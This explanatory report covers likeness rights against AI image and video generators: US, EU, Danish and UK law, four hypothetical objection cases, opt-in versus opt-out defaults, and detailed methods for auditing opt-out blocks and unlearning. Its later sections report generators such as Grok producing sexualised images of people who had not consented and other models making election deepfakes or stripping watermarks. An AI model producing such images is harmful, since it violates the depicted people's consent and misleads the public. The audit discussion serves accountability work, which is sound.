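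Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (2026) that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. The EFF also signed a letter urging the committee not to advance the bill in its current form. The notary rule and the 14-day wait give Mullin's argument some force, as does the gap between the penalties. A site that hasn't made a good-faith effort to comply risks up to $750,000 for keeping one unlawful replica, but the bill doesn't require it to restore a lawful one.

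The committee approved the bill unanimously the next day, June 18 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). Three Republicans who voted for it, including Ted Cruz, raised First Amendment concerns (Cogent Strategies, *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*). S&P Global reported support from Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms. The clause protecting general tools may help explain the technology firms' support. On September 30, Cruz alone blocked the bill on the Senate floor (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). It had not become law by early December.

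If Congress passes the bill, it will take effect 180 days later. It would override state claims over replicas in films, songs and other expressive works, but not claims under laws that existed on January 2, 2025, such as Tennessee's, or laws that deal with sexual or election-related replicas.

### Erasure and objection in Europe

The GDPR is the only law in the table that gives a person a direct claim against the developer of a general model. If the teacher lives in the EU and a developer trained on her staff portrait, the developer has processed her personal data, usually on the basis of its "legitimate interests". Article 21 lets her object because of her particular situation. The developer must then stop processing the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. If it can't, Article 17 entitles her to have the data erased. The developer normally has a month to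 answer and can extend that by two months for complex requests.

Both rights have limits. Article 17 doesn't apply when the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A developer may also reply that it can't tell which of several billion pictures show her. Article 11 allows this reply unless she provides enough information to identify them, which again means giving the developer a picture of her face.

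British performers may need data protection law more than most. John Enser, a lawyer quoted in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), said they have "no direct protections" against digital replicas. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) suggested that performers without a clear copyright claim could try using the right to erasure.

#### How OpenAI weighs a request

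OpenAI has published the factors it considers when someone asks it to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. It considers whether the person has a public role and whether the information relates to that role, how old and how sensitive the information is, and what harm it could do. It also counts it in favor of removal if the person was a child at the time, and against removal if the information contributes to public debate.

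Suppose ChatGPT tells people that a plumber faced a fraud charge ten years ago but leaves out the acquittal. The charge is relevant because OpenAI gives weight to information that helps people judge professional services. But the information is old and incomplete, and a court has settled the matter, so OpenAI's criteria favor removal. Without a court ruling, the plumber's case would be weaker, because OpenAI judges accuracy from the evidence people send and can't investigate disputed facts. No single factor decides a case, though one strong factor can outweigh several weaker ones. Someone whose request OpenAI refuses can complain to a data protection authority.

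A generated picture of the teacher asleep at her desk shows something that never happened, so asking whether it is accurate or out of date doesn't help decide her request. Her private role and the possible harm to her career are more useful criteria, and both favor her.

#### A missing name and missing data

A developer that grants an erasure request can block the name, edit the weights or delete the photos, but each measure is incomplete on its own. Blocking the actor's name leaves her face in the weights. Editing the weights leaves her photos on the developer's servers, where they could be used to train the next model. Deleting the photos doesn't change the existing model.

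OpenAI's procedure stops information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, but the company doesn't promise to remove it from the model. In a 2024 complaint, the Austrian privacy group noyb described a public figure who asked OpenAI to correct a wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block data in responses to certain prompts, such as the person's name, but couldn't correct the date.

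European regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board took a stricter view in December 2024, advising that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, whether by attacking the model or by ordinary prompting, is insignificant. An image model that draws the actor when a user types her name would have trouble passing that test, though it might pass for the teacher.

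### Denmark's proposal and the AI Act

In 2025 Denmark's government proposed amending its copyright law to protect everyone's appearance and voice against realistic digital imitations. Publishing such an imitation would require consent until 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The teacher wouldn't need to be famous or show that her face has commercial value. But the proposal covers only making imitations available to the public, so it wouldn't apply to a picture that her pupil generates and keeps to himself, or to the model that made it. The government aimed for the amendment to take effect on March 31, 2026, but set that date before parliament had voted, so anyone who wants to rely on the amendment would need to check what parliament finally adopted.

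Article 50 of the EU AI Act addresses deception by requiring developers to mark generated media in a form that software can detect, and people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil the work. The Act doesn't give the person shown a right to refuse, so a deepfake of the actor can comply with Article 50 and still violate her wishes.

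### Four requests

In each of these cases, the law may protect the user who publishes a picture without obliging a company to generate it. The First Amendment restricts the government, so an American company can honor a person's request not to be depicted even if no court would enforce it.

#### A politician objects to satire

A finance minister might ask a developer to block her face because users keep generating realistic videos of her burning banknotes. She can argue that people who see a clip reposted without its caption won't know it is a joke. Synthetic voices have already deceived voters. In January 2024, people in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

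Satirists can answer that ridicule of the powerful is the speech that most needs protection, and that a minister would object most to the most effective jokes. American courts have mostly agreed. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let a televangelist collect damages for the distress a crude parody caused him. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked a California law against deceptive election media after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. The NO FAKES Act also exempts satire, and the GDPR's exception for expression also supports protecting it.

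A developer can therefore refuse the minister's request. It should still act against a realistic clip in which she appears to announce a false election date, whether or not she complains. OpenAI's opt-out list went further than the law requires, because public figures could join without giving a reason. If the minister joined, the satirists would have to use another tool.

#### An estate objects to a historical drama

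A filmmaker uses a video model to recreate a civil rights leader who died decades ago, and the leader's children object. They can argue that viewers may mistake generated footage for a recording, unlike a performance by an actor in makeup. The dead can't correct the record, and in most of the United States nobody can sue for defaming them. The GDPR gives the family no claim either, because it covers only living people.

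Filmmakers argue that families shouldn't control history. In 2018 a California appeals court rejected a claim by the film star Olivia de Havilland, then 101, over her portrayal in the television series *Feud*, holding that a person portrayed in such a work "does not own history". Heirs with a veto could demand flattering scripts. Copyright already has a similar effect. The director of the 2014 film *Selma* wrote new speeches for Martin Luther King Jr. because another studio held the film rights to the real ones.

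The NO FAKES Act would exempt historical and biographical portrayals, including partly fictional ones, unless they create the false impression that the person really took part. The estate's right would last ten years after the death and could be renewed every five years, up to 70 years after the death, if the estate kept using the likeness. King died in 1968, so his estate could keep the right until 2038 if it registered within 90 days of the law taking effect and kept renewing. It would have to show recent authorized use, but a commercially available recording in which he is identifiable would be enough.

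A developer can refuse the estate's request to block a clearly labeled drama. It has better reason to grant a request to block short clips with no story or label, such as the Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a shop.

#### A private person objects to pictures of a news event

A teacher carries two pupils out of a burning school, and newspapers around the world publish a photo of the rescue. People soon use AI to generate fake scenes from the fire, some of which show her leaving other children behind. She asks developers to block their models from generating her face.

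A news organization might want to reconstruct the rescue. Because she has become part of a public event, American law gives her little help. In *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), a family once held hostage by escaped convicts sued *Life* over staged photographs that showed violence they hadn't suffered. The Supreme Court set aside their award because the story was of public interest and the jury hadn't been told to require proof that the magazine had knowingly or recklessly published falsehoods. The NO FAKES Act also exempts replicas in genuine news reports if they are relevant to the story. Unlike its exemption for historical works, the one for news has no condition about misleading viewers.

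But she never sought attention, and journalists already have the real photo. An invented scene adds no evidence about the fire, and she could lose a job over it. Of the four requesters, she has the best case for a block on generated pictures. The developer can block them and still let its chatbot give a true account of the fire. Removing that account would be much harder to justify. In Europe she could also object under the GDPR. She would have a good chance against an image generator but a weaker one against a newspaper, because the regulation requires countries to make exemptions for journalism.

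#### An actor objects to a fan's picture

A fan generates a photorealistic picture of the actor as a starship captain and posts it on a fan page for free. Fans have long drawn their favorite performers, and the picture may bring her attention. In *ETW v. Jireh* (2003), a US appeals court let an artist sell prints of a painting of Tiger Woods without the golfer's permission. But in 2001, California's highest court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with realistic drawings of the Three Stooges, because he had added too little of his own. The same objection could be made to a portrait that software generates from one sentence.

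The actor can argue that her face in a role is exactly what she sells. One fan's picture does no damage, but a million might reduce what a studio will pay her, and she can't choose which roles strangers give her. The NO FAKES Act would favor her over the fan. It would cover free pictures as well as paid ones, and its exceptions don't mention fan art, so the fan would owe her at least $5,000 unless the picture qualified as commentary. She would still have no claim against the developer. Under current US law, the fan's free picture is probably lawful in most states, and the developer can refuse her request. But granting it would restrict expression less than granting the minister's, because a user who wants a starship captain can have one with another face.

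### The dispute over defaults

A company needs a default rule for the many people who never contact it. OpenAI chose an opt-out rule for images of public figures, which Joanne Jang defended as a way to keep valuable uses and avoid having employees judge who is important. An opt-in rule would also require employees to make that judgment, because the company would need exceptions for historical and political figures such as Napoleon or a sitting president.

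The EFF's objection to the NO FAKES Act supports part of Jang's argument, since people can use a right to remove pictures to remove criticism too. But the EFF is objecting to a law, which doesn't commit it to a position on private companies' opt-out lists.

SAG-AFTRA and CAA have argued for permission in advance. SAG-AFTRA's main reason is that rightsholders can't find every use, and the number of models makes this harder. If each objection takes half an hour, the teacher would need ten hours to write to twenty developers, and another developer could launch a model the following week. CAA's chief executive, Bryan Lourd, urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act and wrote, as Inquisitr reported, that everyone should have "the right to say no to an unwelcome use of our likeness". That wording would also fit an opt-out rule.

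The same ambiguity appears in the open letter that Equity, the British performers' union, sent to Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy in November 2026. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) quotes its demand for rights over personality for every "performer, politician or member of the public". The letter had more than 6,000 signatories, including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Cate Blanchett (Bryant, 2026, *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*). Under Equity's plan, professional performers would get a property right that they could license for agreed uses and periods, while everyone would be able to object to unauthorized replicas. Performers would therefore be asked for permission first, but the teacher might still have to find a picture and complain. The government said it would open a consultation on digital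 replicas before the end of the year.

The NO FAKES Act would require authorization before anyone publishes a replica, which is an opt-in rule for users. But a site would not have to act until someone reports a file, so the people depicted would still have to find the replicas themselves.

Requiring opt-in for every picture would also take a lot of work. If 1% of the 3 billion images made each week with OpenAI's models showed a real person other than the user, 30 million pictures a week would need that person's consent, including birthday cards and retouched wedding photos. Most of the people shown wouldn't mind, and asking them all would make the tool much less useful.

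A company doesn't need one default for every picture, because the arguments on each side are strongest in different cases. Expression matters most when a user names a public figure in an ordinary or satirical scene, and public figures usually have staff who can find an opt-out form. A developer could allow these pictures until the person objects. The burden of objecting matters most when a user uploads a photo of a private person, who may never learn of it. In that case, a developer could allow simple retouching but require the depicted person's consent before placing them in a new scene. The teacher would then be protected without registering anywhere, provided the company asked her for consent rather than relying on her pupil's word.

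## Auditing whether requests are honored

A company can tell the actor that it has accepted her request, but she can't see what strangers generate, and she learns little by typing her own name a few times. An auditor could learn more by measuring five things, because a company can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Share of valid requests that the company grants | Omits people who gave up on the form |
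| Delay | Time from the request until test attempts stop producing the person | A confirmation email may arrive before anything changes |
| Remaining depictions | Share of attempts that still produce the person | Looks good if the model could never draw them |
| Wrong blocks | Share of harmless requests about other people that the company refuses | Companies refuse requests for many other reasons |
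| Survival | Remaining depictions, measured again after each update | Companies can change a filter without announcing it |

### A test with volunteers

An auditor could recruit 200 volunteers, a few with public careers and most without, who agree in writing to appear in harmless generated scenes. The test would run like this:

1. The auditor tries to generate each volunteer from their name, from a description and from an uploaded photo, using the same prompts for everyone.
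2. The auditor picks half of the volunteers at random. They enroll through the ordinary form and don't mention the test, so the company can't give them special treatment.
3. The other half, the controls, don't enroll until the test is over.
4. The auditor makes a few attempts for each enrolled volunteer every day to see when the block begins.
5. After a month, the auditor repeats all the attempts for both groups, and does so again after each new model.

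The controls are there because companies change their safeguards for reasons unrelated to any opt-out list. These invented results for uploaded photos show how the comparison works:

| | Depicted before | Depicted after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled volunteers | 90% | 12% | −78 points |
| Controls | 90% | 75% | −15 points |

The company had apparently tightened its general filters during the month, which accounts for 15 points. Enrolling accounts for the other 63.

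Some of the controls should be siblings of enrolled volunteers. If the company refuses harmless edits of the siblings' photos more often than those of unrelated controls, the difference measures how often it wrongly blocks people because they look like someone enrolled.

The auditor also has to record whether a model refused a prompt or produced a picture of nobody recognizable. Hoag and colleagues ran 56 prompts for the actor Daniel Craig across fourteen models. The models or their filters refused 7 prompts, and 19 produced a picture that the detection software recognized as containing a celebrity or other protected subject. The other 30 produced a picture in which the software recognized nobody. If an auditor counted those 30 as successful blocks, a model that draws Craig badly would get credit for protecting him.

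### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the auditor makes $n$ attempts to depict the actor and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Three hundred clean attempts show only that the rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a user who tried 70 times would have an even chance of getting her face. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor needs 3,000 clean attempts.

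The formula assumes independent attempts, and repeated attempts with one prompt aren't independent. If the auditor makes ten pictures from each of 30 prompts, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 pictures contain as much information as

$$\frac{300}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} \approx 81$$

independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 3.7%. Using more prompts helps more than making more pictures from each.

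The bound also doesn't show why the attempts failed. Before crediting a company with blocking someone, the auditor needs evidence that the model could otherwise draw them. Alper and colleagues designed a check that needs no photo of the person. It generates four pictures from a name and measures how much the faces differ, because a model that has learned a face tends to repeat it. It also measures how closely the typical face for that name resembles those for other names, since models tend to give unfamiliar names similar generic faces. In tests on real names and slightly altered ones, such as "Jodie Foster" and "Jolie Fuster", the check told the two kinds apart 79% of the time for one older model, and 90% of the time among the more famous half. For the other three models, accuracy was 72% to 75% overall. The check is accurate enough for choosing whom to test, but not for telling any one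 person that a model has never learned their face.

### Testing a list of ten thousand people

Generating 300 images of each of 10,000 people would take 3 million images for one model and one kind of prompt. Testing three versions each of 20 model families would take 180 million, so an auditor has to sample people as well as prompts.

If the auditor picks 300 people at random from the list and finds no failures, the 3/n rule, with n as the number of people, implies that fewer than about 1% of the list, or 100 people, are likely to have a block that fails in a way the test can detect. Ten attempts per person are enough to find the worst failures. Someone the model still depicts in half of attempts would show up at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time, but someone it depicts in 2% of attempts would show up only 18% of the time. The auditor can therefore start with 3,000 pictures and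 make several hundred more for anyone who appears even once, and for a few people who don't.

A purely random sample could include almost no famous people if most of the people on the list are teachers. Alper and colleagues faced a similar problem with about 190,000 Wikipedia biographies, most of them about obscure people. They grouped people by how often readers viewed their pages and sampled evenly across the groups. An auditor could do the same and then weight the results to match the whole list.

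Audits also need to include extra people from small groups. Of the 1,269 people in that dataset, 938 were White and 73 were Black. If an audit of the same people found no failures, it would put an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.3% for the White group but 4% for the Black group.

Sampling from the list requires someone to see it. The registry could draw the names itself and ask each person for consent before passing anything to the auditor, though people who agree may differ from those who don't.

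### The auditor's own mistakes

An auditor who makes thousands of pictures needs software to decide which ones show the person, and that software has errors of its own. Let $d$ be the true share of pictures that show the person, $h$ the share of those that the software catches, and $f$ the share of other pictures that it wrongly flags. The share it flags in total is

$$r = dh + (1-d)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{r-f}{h-f}$$

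If the software catches 80% of depictions ($h$) and wrongly flags 1% of other pictures ($f$), then 30 flags in 1,000 pictures imply a true share of about 2.5% instead of 3%. The auditor can estimate $f$ by comparing enrolled volunteers' photos with pictures generated from the controls. If the software flags nothing in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the true share is 1% when the software catches every depiction, but $3/(0.6 \times 300)$, or 1.7%, when it catches 60%.

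Hoag and colleagues tested how well fourteen AI models could judge whether protected subjects appeared in images, using 14,809 labeled images of celebrities, characters and logos. The best model was right 67.7% of the time and tended to report protected subjects that weren't there. That is accurate enough to rank services roughly, but not to determine whether a service is successfully blocking images of a particular person.

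An auditor who uses the same face matcher and threshold as the company's output check will find no failures, because the company has already blocked every picture the matcher would flag. The auditor needs a different program or human reviewers. Volunteers could judge pictures of themselves mixed with pictures of others, without being told which prompts produced which pictures.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind for a generator's opt-out list. The closest evidence comes from audits of other kinds of request and from tests of generators' general rules.

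### Audits of removal requests

The clearest experiment on whether a company acts on reports concerns sexual images posted on X, formerly Twitter. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated nude pictures of five invented women and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that they resembled no real person. They posted each picture ten times, from ten new accounts, for 50 posts in total. They then reported 25 posts as copyright infringement and 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity, and monitored the posts for three weeks.

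X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the other 25 pictures and took no action against the accounts that had posted those.

The result is less precise than 25 out of 25 suggests. X removed each woman's pictures within minutes of each other, so it may have made about five decisions instead of 25. Zero removals in 25 independent decisions would put the 95% upper bound on X's removal rate for nudity reports at 11%, but zero in five puts it at 45%. The difference between the two routes is still too large to be chance, but it may have another explanation. X's nudity form asked for an official ID and its copyright form didn't, so X may have had more reason to doubt nudity reports from people who don't exist.

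The copyright route wouldn't help the teacher, because she doesn't own the copyright in a picture that her pupil generated. The audit also predates the US law that now requires removal within 48 hours. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, Hindi (2026) reports that Li thinks the law could fix the failure the audit found, but that it leaves victims to search for the pictures and report them again on each new site. Repeating the experiment now would test whether the law has fixed that failure.

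Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* evaluated seven services that charge from $19.99 to more than $1,000 a year to remove people from people-search sites, which sell personal details such as addresses. The researchers found 332 listings for 28 volunteers on 13 sites, signed the volunteers up for the services, and checked again after a week, a month and four months. Schneier (2024), in *People-Search Site Removal Services Largely Ineffective*, quotes the finding that every volunteer still appeared on some of the sites at every check. After four months, the services had removed 117 listings, or 35%, The Record reported.

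Four other volunteers sent their own opt-out requests, and 70% of their listings disappeared within a week, compared with 0% to 58.7% for the paid services, according to Consumer Reports. Four people are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that an intermediary may not do better than a direct request. The researchers recruited half of the volunteers from California and half from New York, which had no comparable privacy law. New Yorkers did slightly better, so California's law as it stood then made no visible difference.

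The Consumer Reports test didn't check whether removed people later reappeared under new listings. A Consumer Reports researcher explained on a privacy forum that the team had limited time and money and had mostly seen listings stay deleted over periods as long as the test. Skipping this check would be more serious in an audit of generators, because a block can stop working as soon as a new model is released.

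### Outside tests of image generators

Reporters have tested generators with their own faces, which avoids the problem of consent. In January 2026, X announced restrictions on sexualized pictures made with Grok, the chatbot from its sister company xAI. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often telling Grok that the person hadn't consented.

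The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in one test and for 29 of 43 about two weeks later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts.

Reuters couldn't tell whether Grok's fall from 82% to 67% reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. Randomness could plausibly explain the fall, because a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. More prompts would have addressed this problem, but a control group wouldn't have. Grok's failures to comply were also hard to classify. It called a request inappropriate in only seven cases, and otherwise gave no answer, showed a generic error or drew someone else.

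Researchers could study Grok's output on X at scale because its account posted the images publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 41% sexualized women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a statistical model and estimated 65%, which included sexualized images of men and children. The estimates differ by over a million images, partly because the two organizations defined the problem differently. An audit of likeness requests would need to decide in advance whether a cartoon or a half-turned face counts as a depiction.

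Results like these go out of date quickly. In the spring of 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested how readily generators would make fake election images, and it repeated the prompts in October. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that in October Meta AI made a fake executive order it had refused to make in April, and that Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. ChatGPT had become stricter and answered with cartoons. The rerun covered six generators, and Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company showed real improvement.

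The earlier round also found that ChatGPT's fast mode would remove a "fictional" watermark from a fake government memo, while its slower mode refused. An auditor who tested only one mode would have reported a result that was wrong for the other.

The choice of prompts can affect an audit's results as much as its date. In the same month that ChatGPT produced cartoons for the Brennan Center, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator made images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center's prompts were about election fraud and NewsGuard's were about named politicians, so both results can be right.

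Gemini refused Reuters' prompts in January, but when WIRED later tried a different set, Gemini made a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand (IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*). ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked WIRED's prompts. None of these tests involved someone who had asked a company not to depict them. Sora's failure to block Bryan Cranston became public through his complaint, not through an audit.

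### Checking the weights

A developer that erases the actor from a model may want to show that it has removed her rather than merely hidden her. Researchers usually judge this kind of unlearning by how closely the edited model matches one retrained from scratch without her photos.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that this definition fails because different datasets can produce the same model. Suppose a model has a single weight, which training sets to the average of the data. If the data are 2, 4 and 6, the weight is 4. If the developer deletes the 4 and retrains on 2 and 6, the weight is still 4. An auditor who sees only the weight can't tell whether the developer deleted anything, and a developer that did nothing could truthfully claim that its model matches the retrained one.

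Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it used a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. For the actor, the developer would have to record which photos it removed and how it trained the model, so that the auditor could repeat some of the steps and compare the results. This is easier for some erasure methods, such as UCE, which calculates the new weights with a formula. An auditor with the original weights and the list of names could rerun the calculation and check that the answer is the same. That would prove that the developer made the edit, but the auditor would still have to generate pictures to find out whether it works.

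The 2025 paper *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* agrees that nobody can generally audit closeness to a retrained model, but proposes a criterion that an auditor can test on outputs. The model's outputs should be statistically independent of the information it was meant to forget, while the model remains useful. The paper proves that these conditions together recover the guarantee that the older definition aimed for. This criterion suits the actor, who cares mostly about what the model draws, better than it suits someone with a legal right to erasure, who may object to the data remaining in the weights even if no picture ever reveals it.

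Testing outputs also can't rule out that someone will restore an erased face. With an open-weight model, an auditor could check how easily this can be done by training the edited model on one or two photos of the actor, doing the same for a volunteer the model has never seen, and comparing how quickly it learns each face. If it learns the actor's face much faster, the weights probably still contain information about it.

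### Who could run the audits

| Approach | What it can reveal | What developers would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | How often the auditor's own attempts succeed | Permission to test, ordinary accounts, version numbers, reasons for refusals |
| Access to logs | What real users received | A sample of stored pictures, their match scores, and the dates of changes to the list |
| Regulators' powers | Records that a company wouldn't volunteer | Complete records, kept long enough to inspect |
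| Transparency reports | Totals for the whole service | Counts with denominators, defined the same way each time |

Outside testing needs the least cooperation from companies. Reuters and the Brennan Center needed only accounts. But an auditor who makes thousands of attempts to depict real people looks like an abuser, and the company may ban the account before the audit is finished. Written permission would prevent a ban, but the results are only reliable if the company applies the same filters to the auditor's accounts as to everyone else's. Auditors also need to know why an attempt was blocked, because a generic error doesn't show whether the cause was an opt-out or a nudity filter. Companies could give auditors the reason only for volunteers who consent, which wouldn't reveal who else has opted out.

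Logs are the only way to learn how often users still get pictures of a listed person. If one picture in 10,000 shows a listed person, a random sample of 10,000 stored pictures would contain about one, so the auditor should oversample pictures that the company's face matcher scored just below its threshold. Because users expected their pictures to stay private, the company could keep them on its own servers and let the auditor run a second face matcher there, taking away only the counts.

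Canada's investigation of Grok shows the value of a regulator's questions and the limits of a weak mandate. In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes asking how many non-consensual deepfakes Grok had made. X reported removing 126 posts after complaints from Canadian users. xAI replied that it had no reliable way to count cases in its standalone app, so it couldn't have audited itself either.

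The commissioner recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could demonstrate that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, and BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* notes that the office can't force them to comply. They did commit to quarterly reports and to yearly audits by an independent firm, with statistics on how well the safeguards work. California's rule for data brokers is stronger because it legally requires outside audits from 2028.

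Transparency reports cost developers the least and are the easiest to make flattering. X told the commissioner that its changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. Without knowing the original total, the commissioner couldn't tell how many pictures remained. OpenAI's published evaluations include totals, but they test its general filters, not its opt-out list. A useful report on likeness requests would state how many people applied, how many the company accepted, the typical and longest delays, how many attempts got past the block in testing, and how many blocked users successfully appealed. The company should commit to the definitions and test prompts before it sees the results, and an outside auditor should hold a second set of prompts that the company's engineers have never seen.
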